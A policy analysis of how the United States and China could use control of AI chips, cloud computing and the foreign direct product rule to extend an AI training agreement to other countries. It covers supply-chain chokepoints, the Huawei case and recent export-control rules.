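# Using control of AI chips and cloud computing to extend a US–China AI agreement to other countries

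## Why a two-country AI agreement does not bind anyone else

The United States and China are home to most of the companies that build the most capable AI models, so proposals to limit AI development tend to begin with them. The two countries might agree, for example, to ban training runs above a certain size or the release of models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Such an agreement would not bind a company in Paris, Abu Dhabi or Seoul, which could carry on as before and might eventually build the kind of model the agreement prohibited. Each government could forbid its own companies to move the work abroad, but it could not give orders to other countries' companies.

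Trade restrictions may offer a way to limit AI development in countries that have not signed the agreement. Training large AI models requires many specialised chips, called accelerators. The United States and, to a much smaller degree, China can restrict the supply of these chips and access to the data centres that rent them out. A country without access to the chips cannot train a large model, whether or not it has signed the agreement.

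If the United States and China both paused AI development without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest actor would catch up, "likely in a couple of years", according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They estimated that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence.

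That second figure is uncertain. It is the time a rival would need to reach the present frontier, and the draft concedes that the time from there to superintelligence is unclear. It also assumes the gap between the leaders and the rest as of 2025, when nobody had paused, and a pause would change that gap. Researchers and investors who could no longer pursue frontier work in the United States or China would look elsewhere, which would speed up the followers. But followers also learn a good deal from the leaders' newest models, and a pause would leave them no new ones to learn from. Which effect would be larger is hard to say. The halt MIRI has in mind could last decades, so it would need some way to deal with the countries outside it even if the true figure were five years instead of two.

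Problems caused by AI development in other countries would also reach the United States and China. If a company outside the agreement publishes an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, people in both countries can download it.

### What treaty law permits

Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. Article 35 adds that the third state must accept any obligations expressly and in writing. China is a party to the convention. The United States signed it in 1970 and never ratified it, but the State Department treats much of it as customary law. The principle that treaties do not bind outsiders is also much older than the convention.

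The United Nations Security Council offers a partial way to bind other countries. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, every member state has agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. In 2004 the Council used that power, in Resolution 1540, to require all states to pass laws against the spread of weapons of mass destruction to non-state actors. The United States and China both hold permanent seats, but so do Britain, France and Russia, and any of those three could veto a resolution that stopped its own AI companies from advancing. The Council could therefore hardly impose a limit on them, though it could ratify one they had already accepted.

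Article 34 does not limit the two parties' freedom to decide whom they trade with. The International Court of Justice held in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, that a state need not continue a trade relationship longer than it sees fit unless a treaty or other specific legal duty requires it to. World Trade Organization rules, which are set by treaty, restrict export bans, but they include a security exception whose breadth governments dispute. So the United States and China could not oblige France to respect a limit on training, but they could make it difficult for a French company to buy or rent the chips it would need to exceed that limit.

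### What there is to buy or rent

An accelerator is a processor specialised for training and running AI models. The best-known examples are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. "Compute" means both the capacity of such chips and the total number of operations a developer uses on a model. That total is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. According to the figures Scher and colleagues use, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Their draft would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

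Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip released in 2022. A chip with twice the capacity of an H100 counts as two. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

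An H100 running at half its peak 16-bit speed performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so a thousand of them would reach a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over three weeks. MIRI's draft puts the price of 16 H100s at roughly $500,000 in 2025. At that rate a thousand cost about $31 million, which most governments and many companies could afford. Sixteen chips, the largest group that the draft would allow outside monitored facilities, would need about four years for the same run. A looser limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would take a hundred times as much computing to break, and far fewer countries could manage it. A stricter limit would therefore require the two parties to watch more countries, because more would be able to break it.

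Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, usually takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to make that model. A developer in a third country who starts from an open-weight model can skip the initial training, so control over chips gives the United States and China much less influence over what that developer does.

### Four routes to a country outside the agreement

The bluntest option is for the United States and China to refuse to sell AI chips to any state that stays out of the agreement, and to press other chip-making countries to do the same. The exporters would lose a market, and the excluded state would have a reason to make its own chips or smuggle them in.

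They could instead sell the chips with conditions attached. An export licence might require the buyer to keep the chips in a named data centre, allow inspectors to visit, and let nobody use the chips for a run above the agreed limit. A buyer that broke these conditions could lose the next shipment, but chips already delivered are difficult to take back.

Neither approach is enough if a developer can rent computing, as many companies do. A laboratory in a country with no accelerators can train a model over the internet on someone else's accelerators in another country. Controlling rented computing means requiring cloud providers to identify their customers (know-your-customer rules, as banks call them) and, in stricter versions, to report or refuse certain uses.

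The remaining route is to penalise the firms that supply a violator. Neither government may have direct authority over a distributor in Singapore or a data-centre operator in the Gulf, but if the firm needs American or Chinese goods, the threat of losing them will give it a reason to stop supplying the violator.

The United States has already used versions of all four tools, mostly to keep chips from China, and was still tightening them in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department took steps that month to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The department acted three days before the American and Chinese presidents met. A joint scheme would mean using these tools on other countries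 with help from China, the country they were designed to hold back, and it is far from obvious that the United States could do this while still using them against China.

### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

The United States and China have not yet agreed on any AI limits that could be extended to other countries. As of early December 2026, they have a dialogue, a channel for reporting incidents, and an understanding about military decisions that one side has described in an interview. No public document from the talks contains a training threshold, a rule on releasing models, or a provision for inspection.

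Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the American side, spoke around that time of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and of spreading US practices worldwide. Spreading practices is close to extending an agreement, though practices are much weaker than limits. The protocol would not bind countries outside it, so a criminal group could still download an open-weight model from a company in one of them.

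*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed the alert system to Chinese officials at the first round of talks, in Manhattan on September 20, and that chip export controls were not discussed. That is a large omission, because chips would provide the leverage to extend a limit to other countries. China's Commerce Ministry described the meeting as the two countries' first dialogue on AI and placed it under their existing trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had earlier described it more narrowly, as the first under the Trump administration. After the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that he hoped for protocols on the main shared risks, including runaway AI agents and non-state actors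 (Now Finance, *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*).

Xi made a state visit to Washington within days, and the two governments made official their plans for a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House gave matching accounts of the substance. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The name does not imply that the talks are about superintelligence in MIRI's sense of machines substantially smarter than people at everything. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel for, or what each side would tell the other.

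Some in Washington also wanted to limit where the talks could lead. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Two governments can run export licences in parallel without an international body, so such a scheme might satisfy the objection as worded, though it may not satisfy the sentiment behind it. A commentary from CISS remarked that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda of its own.

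Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent said that the dialogue would cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met on November 19, and the two sides gave different accounts of the meeting. Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. In the Chinese account, presented in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but the account doesn't mention a military understanding. More than a week later, neither government had explained how such an understanding would work,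 as Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported agreement on "minimum guardrails", but this news summary didn't specify what they were, so it is weak evidence that the two countries agreed to a limit.

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article published five days after the Shenzhen summit, still described the round as scheduled for that month and proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. No report of a session has turned up since, though officials could have held it as part of the summit, just as they held the September session during a round of trade talks. Trump and Xi are due to meet again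 in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the unfinished business from Shenzhen is mostly about tariffs.

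## Who controls the supply of AI chips and cloud capacity

Whether the United States and China could keep AI chips from other countries depends on how many companies can make them and which governments those companies answer to. For several steps in making an AI chip, only one to three companies in the world can do the work. Many of those companies are neither American nor Chinese.

### From design to data centre

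Engineers design chips with software that turns a description of what the chip should do into a plan for billions of transistors and checks it for errors. Two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, sold most of this software in 2024. Together with Siemens EDA, a largely American business with a German owner, they held roughly three quarters of the market.

The leading chip designers are American. According to *Beyond Chips*, an analysis by the Washington think tank American Action Forum, chips designed by Nvidia provided 67% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, Google's 18% and Amazon's 11%. Nvidia itself holds far less than 67% of the capacity because it sells its chips to other companies.

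None of the three owns a factory that could make these chips. Such a factory uses light to print the design onto a silicon wafer, one layer at a time. The finest layers call for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon compete with ASML in older machines that use deep ultraviolet light. A factory can print finer details with the older machines by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower and produces more faulty chips.

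Other machines deposit material on the wafer, etch it away and inspect the result. The American Action Forum lists five dominant toolmakers: ASML, the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Measured by value added, the United States accounted for 41% of chipmaking equipment in 2024, and Europe and Japan for 24% each. Some types of machine come almost entirely from one company. Tokyo Electron, for instance, makes nearly all the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive material for EUV printing.

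Chip factories mostly belong to foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. TSMC, of Taiwan, earned 75% of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while Samsung earned 6% and SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry, 5%, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). Those figures include chips for phones and cars. TSMC is even more dominant in accelerators and makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

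An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor. Without it, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding), according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). Samsung may have taken the lead since. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망*, reported an estimate by the broker Bernstein, based on export statistics, that Samsung earned $8.7 billion from HBM in the third quarter and SK hynix $7.6 billion. Both companies are South Korean, so this change would not affect which government could restrict the supply.

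Packaging joins the processor and the memory into one part. TSMC also dominates this step, with a process it calls CoWoS. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) puts its capacity target at 125,000 wafers a month. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, which lets Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, trace them through customs records (Yam News, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成*, 2026).

Assemblers then build the finished chips into servers. The biggest are Taiwanese, including Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron. Foxconn has estimated its share of AI servers at around 40%. American firms such as Dell and Supermicro also sell AI servers. Assembly depends less on rare skills than the earlier steps do, and it takes place in Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and Southeast Asia.

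Most developers rent their chips from cloud companies, the last step in this supply chain. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026). That figure includes ordinary cloud services, such as storage and web hosting, as well as AI.

The AI chip supply chain is unusually narrow, even compared with the one for nuclear technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that many steps in the chain have one to three companies, while each good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. The group is a club of governments that coordinate their nuclear export rules, and the list covers goods with both civilian and weapons uses. Belfield's numbers are a good guide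 to how many companies a regulator would have to watch, but a weaker guide to how many governments would have to cooperate, which depends on where the companies are.

### Where the computing power is, and who owns it

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That leaves about 18% for all other countries combined. The American share is rising, and was 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, according to a Yam News report on the same data. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many are slower models.

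The American figure doesn't seem to depend much on the counting method. Epoch AI looked at large computing clusters in May 2025 and also found about three quarters of their performance in the United States. It put China at 15%, so the Chinese share is less certain. By either count, Germany, France and Japan, once leaders in scientific supercomputing, have very little.

Countries outside the agreement already hold 18% of the world's AI computing power, or about three million of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI estimates exist. These are spread over many countries and owners, and most are in use for other work. But a thousand in the wrong hands would be enough to reach the limit in MIRI's draft within a month.

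Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. The total for all American companies must be higher, because others such as xAI and CoreWeave also own chips. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That count leaves out smuggled chips, which probably explain much of the gap between China's 5% by ownership and 10% by location. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the compute in the country.

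The American shares by location and by ownership are so close only by coincidence. They describe overlapping sets of chips, and location and ownership give Washington different powers. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) make a similar distinction for the whole supply chain, between the activities of firms headquartered in a country and the activities that take place on its territory. Swiss companies, for example, have nine positions in the chain, but only one of the activities takes place in Switzerland. In Vietnam, local firms hold one position, while four are on Vietnamese territory. Liu and Turobov add that neither a firm's headquarters nor an activity's location proves that the government has control.

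Suppose an American cloud company owns a data centre in Malaysia. The Malaysian government can send inspectors into the building, demand a licence, cut off the electricity or, in the extreme case, seize the chips. The US government can do none of these things there, but it can order the company to close a customer's account or hand over its records, and the company can comply from the United States. That power lasts only as long as the company runs the site. After a seizure, the US government could still block new chips, spare parts and software support, but the seized chips would keep working for some time.

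If a Malaysian company had bought the same chips outright, they would be neither in the United States nor owned by an American company, so the United States could rely only on the conditions of the sale and the buyer's wish to buy more. Such chips are the hardest for an agreement to cover, and they make up some part of the 18% outside the United States and China. The size of that part depends on deals such as the one between the United States and the United Arab Emirates. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) reports that this deal included plans for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The United States will keep much more influence over those chips if American companies, rather than Emirati ones, own and operate most of them.

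Owning chips is also different from deciding what runs on them. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) reports that most developers of frontier models don't own the chips they use. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026) counted at least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, that offered DeepSeek's latest model. American companies were therefore earning money by running a Chinese competitor's model on American chips, an outcome few people in Washington would have chosen. American ownership allows the US government to make rules about how the chips are used, but until it does, the owners will rent them to any paying customer.

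Cutting off a country's supply of new AI chips would leave it with the chips it already has. The computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, roughly 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold was sold in the last twelve months, so a country that lost its supply would fall far behind the leaders within a year or two. But a limit fixed in FLOP stays the same as the leaders advance, so if the country's existing chips were enough to break the limit when sales stopped, they would still be enough a year later.

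### What China can make

China's share of this supply is small. Huawei, its leading maker of accelerators, will produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. Those chips will have the computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's output for the year will equal 23 million H100s, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power, or at most 6% at the top of the uncertainty range. Google's chips alone added 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, more than twice what Huawei will make all year.

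Cambricon, Baidu, Alibaba and other Chinese firms also design accelerators, so China's total output is somewhat higher than Huawei's. But they compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory, and several of the limits below apply to all of them.

Fabrication is one limit on China's supply of AI chips. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, and Epoch doubts that Chinese substitutes will be ready before 2030. SMIC must use older machines, and its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei can partly make up for this with larger pieces of silicon, but these are more likely to contain a defect. It made the pieces smaller in its 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, probably to get more working chips from each wafer. In 8-bit calculations, the Ascend 950 is about half as fast as Nvidia's four-year-old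 H100.

Memory is the tighter limit for now. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made in China. Another 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory, about 430,000 will use foreign HBM from old stocks and 2025 smuggling, and the remaining 80,000 will use smuggled HBM. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects them to run out this year. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

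These comparisons probably overstate Huawei's position, since an H100-equivalent measures theoretical speed. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips after it failed to complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers there to help. But Huawei is good at linking very large numbers of chips, which partly makes up for each chip's weakness. The forecasts also look less reassuring in absolute terms. Epoch calculates that, under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, more than half of what Nvidia is making in 2026.

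China currently can't make enough AI chips for its own companies, let alone replace American chips elsewhere. But breaking a strict limit takes very few chips. On paper, about 1,700 Huawei Ascend chips, or about 0.1% of Huawei's production this year, match 1,000 Nvidia H100s. So Beijing's willingness to hold back exports would matter long before Huawei became a serious competitor to Nvidia.

### Control through other governments

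The United States could block sales of finished American accelerators with little outside help, because Nvidia has to obey an American order wherever TSMC makes its chips. But a developer outside the agreement might turn to a designer in another country, which could order a comparable chip from TSMC and fit it with South Korean memory. Preventing that would involve the chokepoints, the stages of production with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can deny the product to others. Several are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan.

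The United States and China wouldn't need all four to cooperate. A chip needs every stage, so closing one is enough if every capable supplier at that stage refuses to sell. Stopping HBM sales would require SK hynix, Samsung and Micron to refuse, and therefore the cooperation of Seoul as well as Washington. ASML alone could keep a new factory from getting EUV machines, but factories that already have them could keep using them. Design software is the stage Washington comes closest to controlling alone, though engineers can still use installed or pirated copies. The US government has further leverage because foreign factories use American equipment, and on that basis it claims legal authority over the chips they make.

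The supplier countries would be third countries under a US–China agreement unless they joined it. None of them can easily make a leading accelerator alone. South Korea comes closest, since Samsung both runs a foundry and makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but Samsung still depends on Dutch, Japanese and American machines. If its chip supply were threatened, South Korea could threaten to withhold memory from other countries. It would then lose sales of HBM, one of its most valuable exports, for which Nvidia is the largest customer. The United States would also run short of HBM, since Micron, the American producer, has less than a fifth of the market and could not fill the gap quickly.

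China also has some leverage of this kind. It supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers use and about 90% of the rare earths they need, according to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). But it has no monopoly on any stage of advanced chipmaking like the one the Netherlands has on EUV machines.

Taiwan makes and packages nearly all of the chips in question, so a joint scheme would work much better with its government's help. It would also be the most awkward partner, because Beijing claims the island as part of China and does not recognise that government. The United States would probably have to make any arrangement with Taipei without China, and China would have to accept that enforcement depended partly on authorities it regards as illegitimate.

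## How US law reaches chips made in other countries

The United States can restrict what companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands export. Under the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), if a factory in Taiwan uses American machines to make an AI chip, the seller can be required to get a US licence before sending the chip to Brazil. This applies even if no American company takes part in the sale and the chip never enters the United States. A US–China agreement would probably rely heavily on the FDPR, because without it American orders would bind only American companies.

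### Which foreign goods fall under US law

The rule is part of the Export Administration Regulations, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. *Part 734*, which defines the goods the regulations cover, contains more than ten versions of the rule for different goods and targets. They all work in much the same way.

BIS first looks at how a company made the item. The rule can apply if the item is the direct product of certain US technology or software, such as a chip laid out with American design software. It can also apply if the item comes from a plant whose major equipment is a direct product of US technology. Major equipment is any equipment essential to production, including testing machines. A machine built in Malaysia counts if its maker used the listed American technology.

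BIS then considers the type of item. The version for advanced computing covers accelerators, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and computers that contain accelerators. A data-centre chip counts if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800. An H100's TPP is more than three times that. Some slower chips also count because they pack enough performance into a small area.

The last test concerns the item's destination, recipient or use. Some versions name countries, others name companies, and one covers supercomputers in China. The seller must have "knowledge" of the destination or use, but the regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, so not asking does not by itself exempt a seller.

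An item that meets all the tests is "subject to" the US regulations, which means only that BIS has authority over it. Separate rules about destinations, buyers and uses determine whether a particular sale needs a licence, and many sales don't.

The de minimis rule separately extends US authority to foreign products based on their American content. A foreign product generally falls under the regulations if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% if the product is going to a country under a near-total embargo, such as Cuba. A chip from TSMC contains little or no American material, so the de minimis rule would not cover it, however many American machines TSMC used to make it. The chip could still fall under the foreign direct product rule, which can apply even when American content is below 25%. For a few goods, any controlled American content is enough.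 These include certain lithography machines bound for advanced chip factories, unless the country that exports them controls those machines itself.

### From one company to the whole world

The first foreign direct product rule dates from 1959, and for six decades it mattered mostly to makers of military and other sensitive goods. BIS then made the rule a major tool against Huawei. In May 2019, BIS added Huawei to the Entity List, which names organisations that cannot receive goods subject to US export controls without a licence. TSMC kept supplying Huawei because the American content of its chips was below the 25% threshold for those controls.

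A year later BIS extended the rule to chips that Huawei designed and foreign factories made with American tools. Huawei could still buy chips that other companies designed, so in August 2020 BIS extended the rule again, to almost any chip made with American tools if Huawei was involved in the transaction. BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* dates the present licence requirement for Huawei to the August 2020 change.

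The next big expansion of the foreign direct product rule targeted a country, Russia. BIS announced two new versions of the rule on February 24, 2022, less than a day after Russian forces invaded Ukraine, according to Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*. One covered a huge range of goods bound for Russia, and the other targeted Russian military buyers. BIS exempted exports from countries that adopted similar controls, and more than 30 countries soon had the exemption.

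In October 2022 BIS wrote versions of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips going to China, for Chinese supercomputers and for 28 listed Chinese organisations. Chinese companies could still buy chips through subsidiaries abroad, so a year later BIS required a licence for sales to any company headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, wherever the company took delivery. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reported 22 embargoed countries at the time, including China and Russia.

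In December 2024, BIS added two versions of the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment, along with controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. These versions are so broad that a Japanese etching machine can fall under them merely because it contains a chip from a factory that uses American equipment, as almost every chip factory does.

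The last step came in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's late plan to require licenses for accelerators worldwide. It expanded section 734.9(h), the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, to cover chips "destined to any location worldwide". The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the plan, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026. But BIS kept the worldwide scope of section 734.9(h). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes this as a major development.

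BIS now claims authority over nearly every advanced accelerator in international trade, but it requires a licence for only some destinations and buyers. It could restrict sales to another country by adding that country to the destinations that require a licence, without extending its authority.

### One chip, several buyers

Suppose a French company designs a data-centre accelerator with a TPP of 8,000, orders it from TSMC and sells it abroad. France and the buyer's country are both outside the US–China agreement. TSMC's factory uses American machines, the chip is well over the speed threshold, and the advanced computing version covers every destination. The chip is therefore subject to US regulations from the moment it leaves the factory. Whether the sale needs a licence depends on the buyer, under the rules in force since November 19, 2026:

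| Buyer | US licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Norwegian company in Norway | No |
| The Norwegian subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes |
| A Norwegian data centre that will rent a large amount of computing to Chinese companies | Yes |
| A Saudi company in Saudi Arabia | Yes |
| A Brazilian company in Brazil | Yes |
| The Brazilian subsidiary of an American company | No, but the seller must report the sale |

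Brazil is one of five countries that BIS added in November because it thought buyers there might pass chips on to China. The requirement for Chinese subsidiaries dates from 2023, but exporters were unsure whether it still applied after the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS (2026) confirmed on May 31 that it did. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) attributes the confusion to BIS's May 2025 announcement.

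The chip remains subject to US regulations after the first sale. If the Norwegian company later resells it to a buyer in Brazil, the company will need a US licence, even though the chip was designed in France and made in Taiwan.

If the factory had no equipment based on the listed American technology, and the designers used no such software, the foreign direct product rule would not apply. The French company could then sell to the Saudi and Brazilian companies without US permission, unless controlled American parts made up more than 25% of the product's value. The US government could still retaliate by refusing to let the French company buy American goods. Avoiding only the American software would not be enough, because the equipment alone would bring the chip under the rule. For now, the rule covers nearly all leading accelerators because no factory is known to make them without American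 equipment.

### Huawei's loss, and its way around the rule

Huawei's case is the best evidence that the rule can work. TSMC kept supplying Huawei for a year after the Entity List decision, when only the de minimis rule restricted its sales. After the May 2020 change, TSMC took no new orders from Huawei, and it stopped shipments that September. Huawei had been its second-largest customer, accounting for about 14% of its revenue in 2019. It is hard to think of another reason for TSMC to give up that much business then.

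Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, and the company dropped from being the world's largest smartphone seller in mid-2020 to outside the top five. The chip shortage was one cause, and Huawei's earlier loss of access to Google's apps was another. Huawei had partly recovered by August 2023, when it was selling a phone with a fairly advanced processor from the Chinese foundry SMIC. The rule therefore set Huawei back by about three years in phones and left it with a weaker supplier.

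Huawei was also an easy target because it was a single well-known company and TSMC knew which orders came from it. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found silicon from TSMC inside a Huawei Ascend accelerator. The silicon matched a chip that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these pieces of silicon and that Huawei had all of them. Each Huawei Ascend 910C uses two, so Huawei had enough for about a million accelerators, more than it produced in all of 2025.

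A company can also avoid a rule that names it by buying through a subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS expanded the Entity List restrictions to cover companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended the change that November, during a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. This shows that Washington will trade away parts of this system in talks with Beijing.

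### What a foundry has to assume

The Sophgo case showed that a foundry can know a chip's layout but may not know what the chip is for or who will end up with it. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) shifted the burden of proof to the exporter. When a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or finer process, BIS now presumes that the chip is a data-centre accelerator. The exporter must either get a licence wherever an accelerator would need one or show that the presumption is wrong.

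*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026), an article in the South Korean trade publication ETNews, describes three ways to do that. The US government can approve the designer, the foundry can verify the chip, or one of 24 approved packaging companies can confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, the basic limit. An H100 has 80 billion. Smaller designers without US approval mostly relied on verification by the foundry or packager.

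That left an opening for a Chinese company to set up a designer in Southeast Asia, split an accelerator into smaller chips that each stayed under the limit, and order them from a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea. In November 2026 BIS closed both verification routes to designers based, or with a parent company, in countries where accelerators need a licence. These designers now need American approval. According to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, the US committee that grants approval considers a designer's compliance record, its ability to prevent misuse of computing, and its relationships with American and foreign companies.

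Chip designers in many friendly countries have so far had temporary authorisation without having to apply. In April, BIS (2026) postponed the application deadline to December 31, after which a designer that has applied can keep the authorisation for only 180 days. If BIS keeps to this timetable, large foreign designers would then need American approval to avoid having their chips treated as accelerators. BIS created this procedure to find Chinese front companies, but could also use it to withhold approval from a designer whose government had rejected an AI agreement.

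### Chips made in China and machines made in Europe

BIS has applied the same reasoning to chips that Chinese companies make in China. Its May 2025 guidance on three Huawei accelerators, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, presumed that their makers had used American technology without the necessary licence. The regulations forbid anyone to knowingly buy, use or service an item involved in a violation. A Malaysian company that ran these chips in Kuala Lumpur could therefore break US law without dealing with an American.

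BIS first announced that using the Huawei chips "anywhere in the world" violated US controls, then reworded the announcement to warn of the risks of using them. China's Commerce Ministry replied that anyone who helped to enforce the guidance might be breaking Chinese law. The United States claims some authority over Huawei's exports to third countries, but a joint limit on those exports would depend in practice on China. In 2025, China wrote its own version of the American rule for rare earths.

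Congress is considering a bill that would put more pressure on allies that make chipmaking machines. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would give allied governments, including the Dutch and the Japanese, 150 days to bring their rules on selling and repairing advanced machines in China into line with American ones. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' equipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The Netherlands already keeps ASML's EUV machines and some older models out of China. The bill would cover more of the older models and restrict the repair of machines already there.

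China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue last year, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the MATCH Act would only make Chinese competitors develop their own machines faster. ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, but SMIC's progress after 2020 suggests the concern is reasonable.

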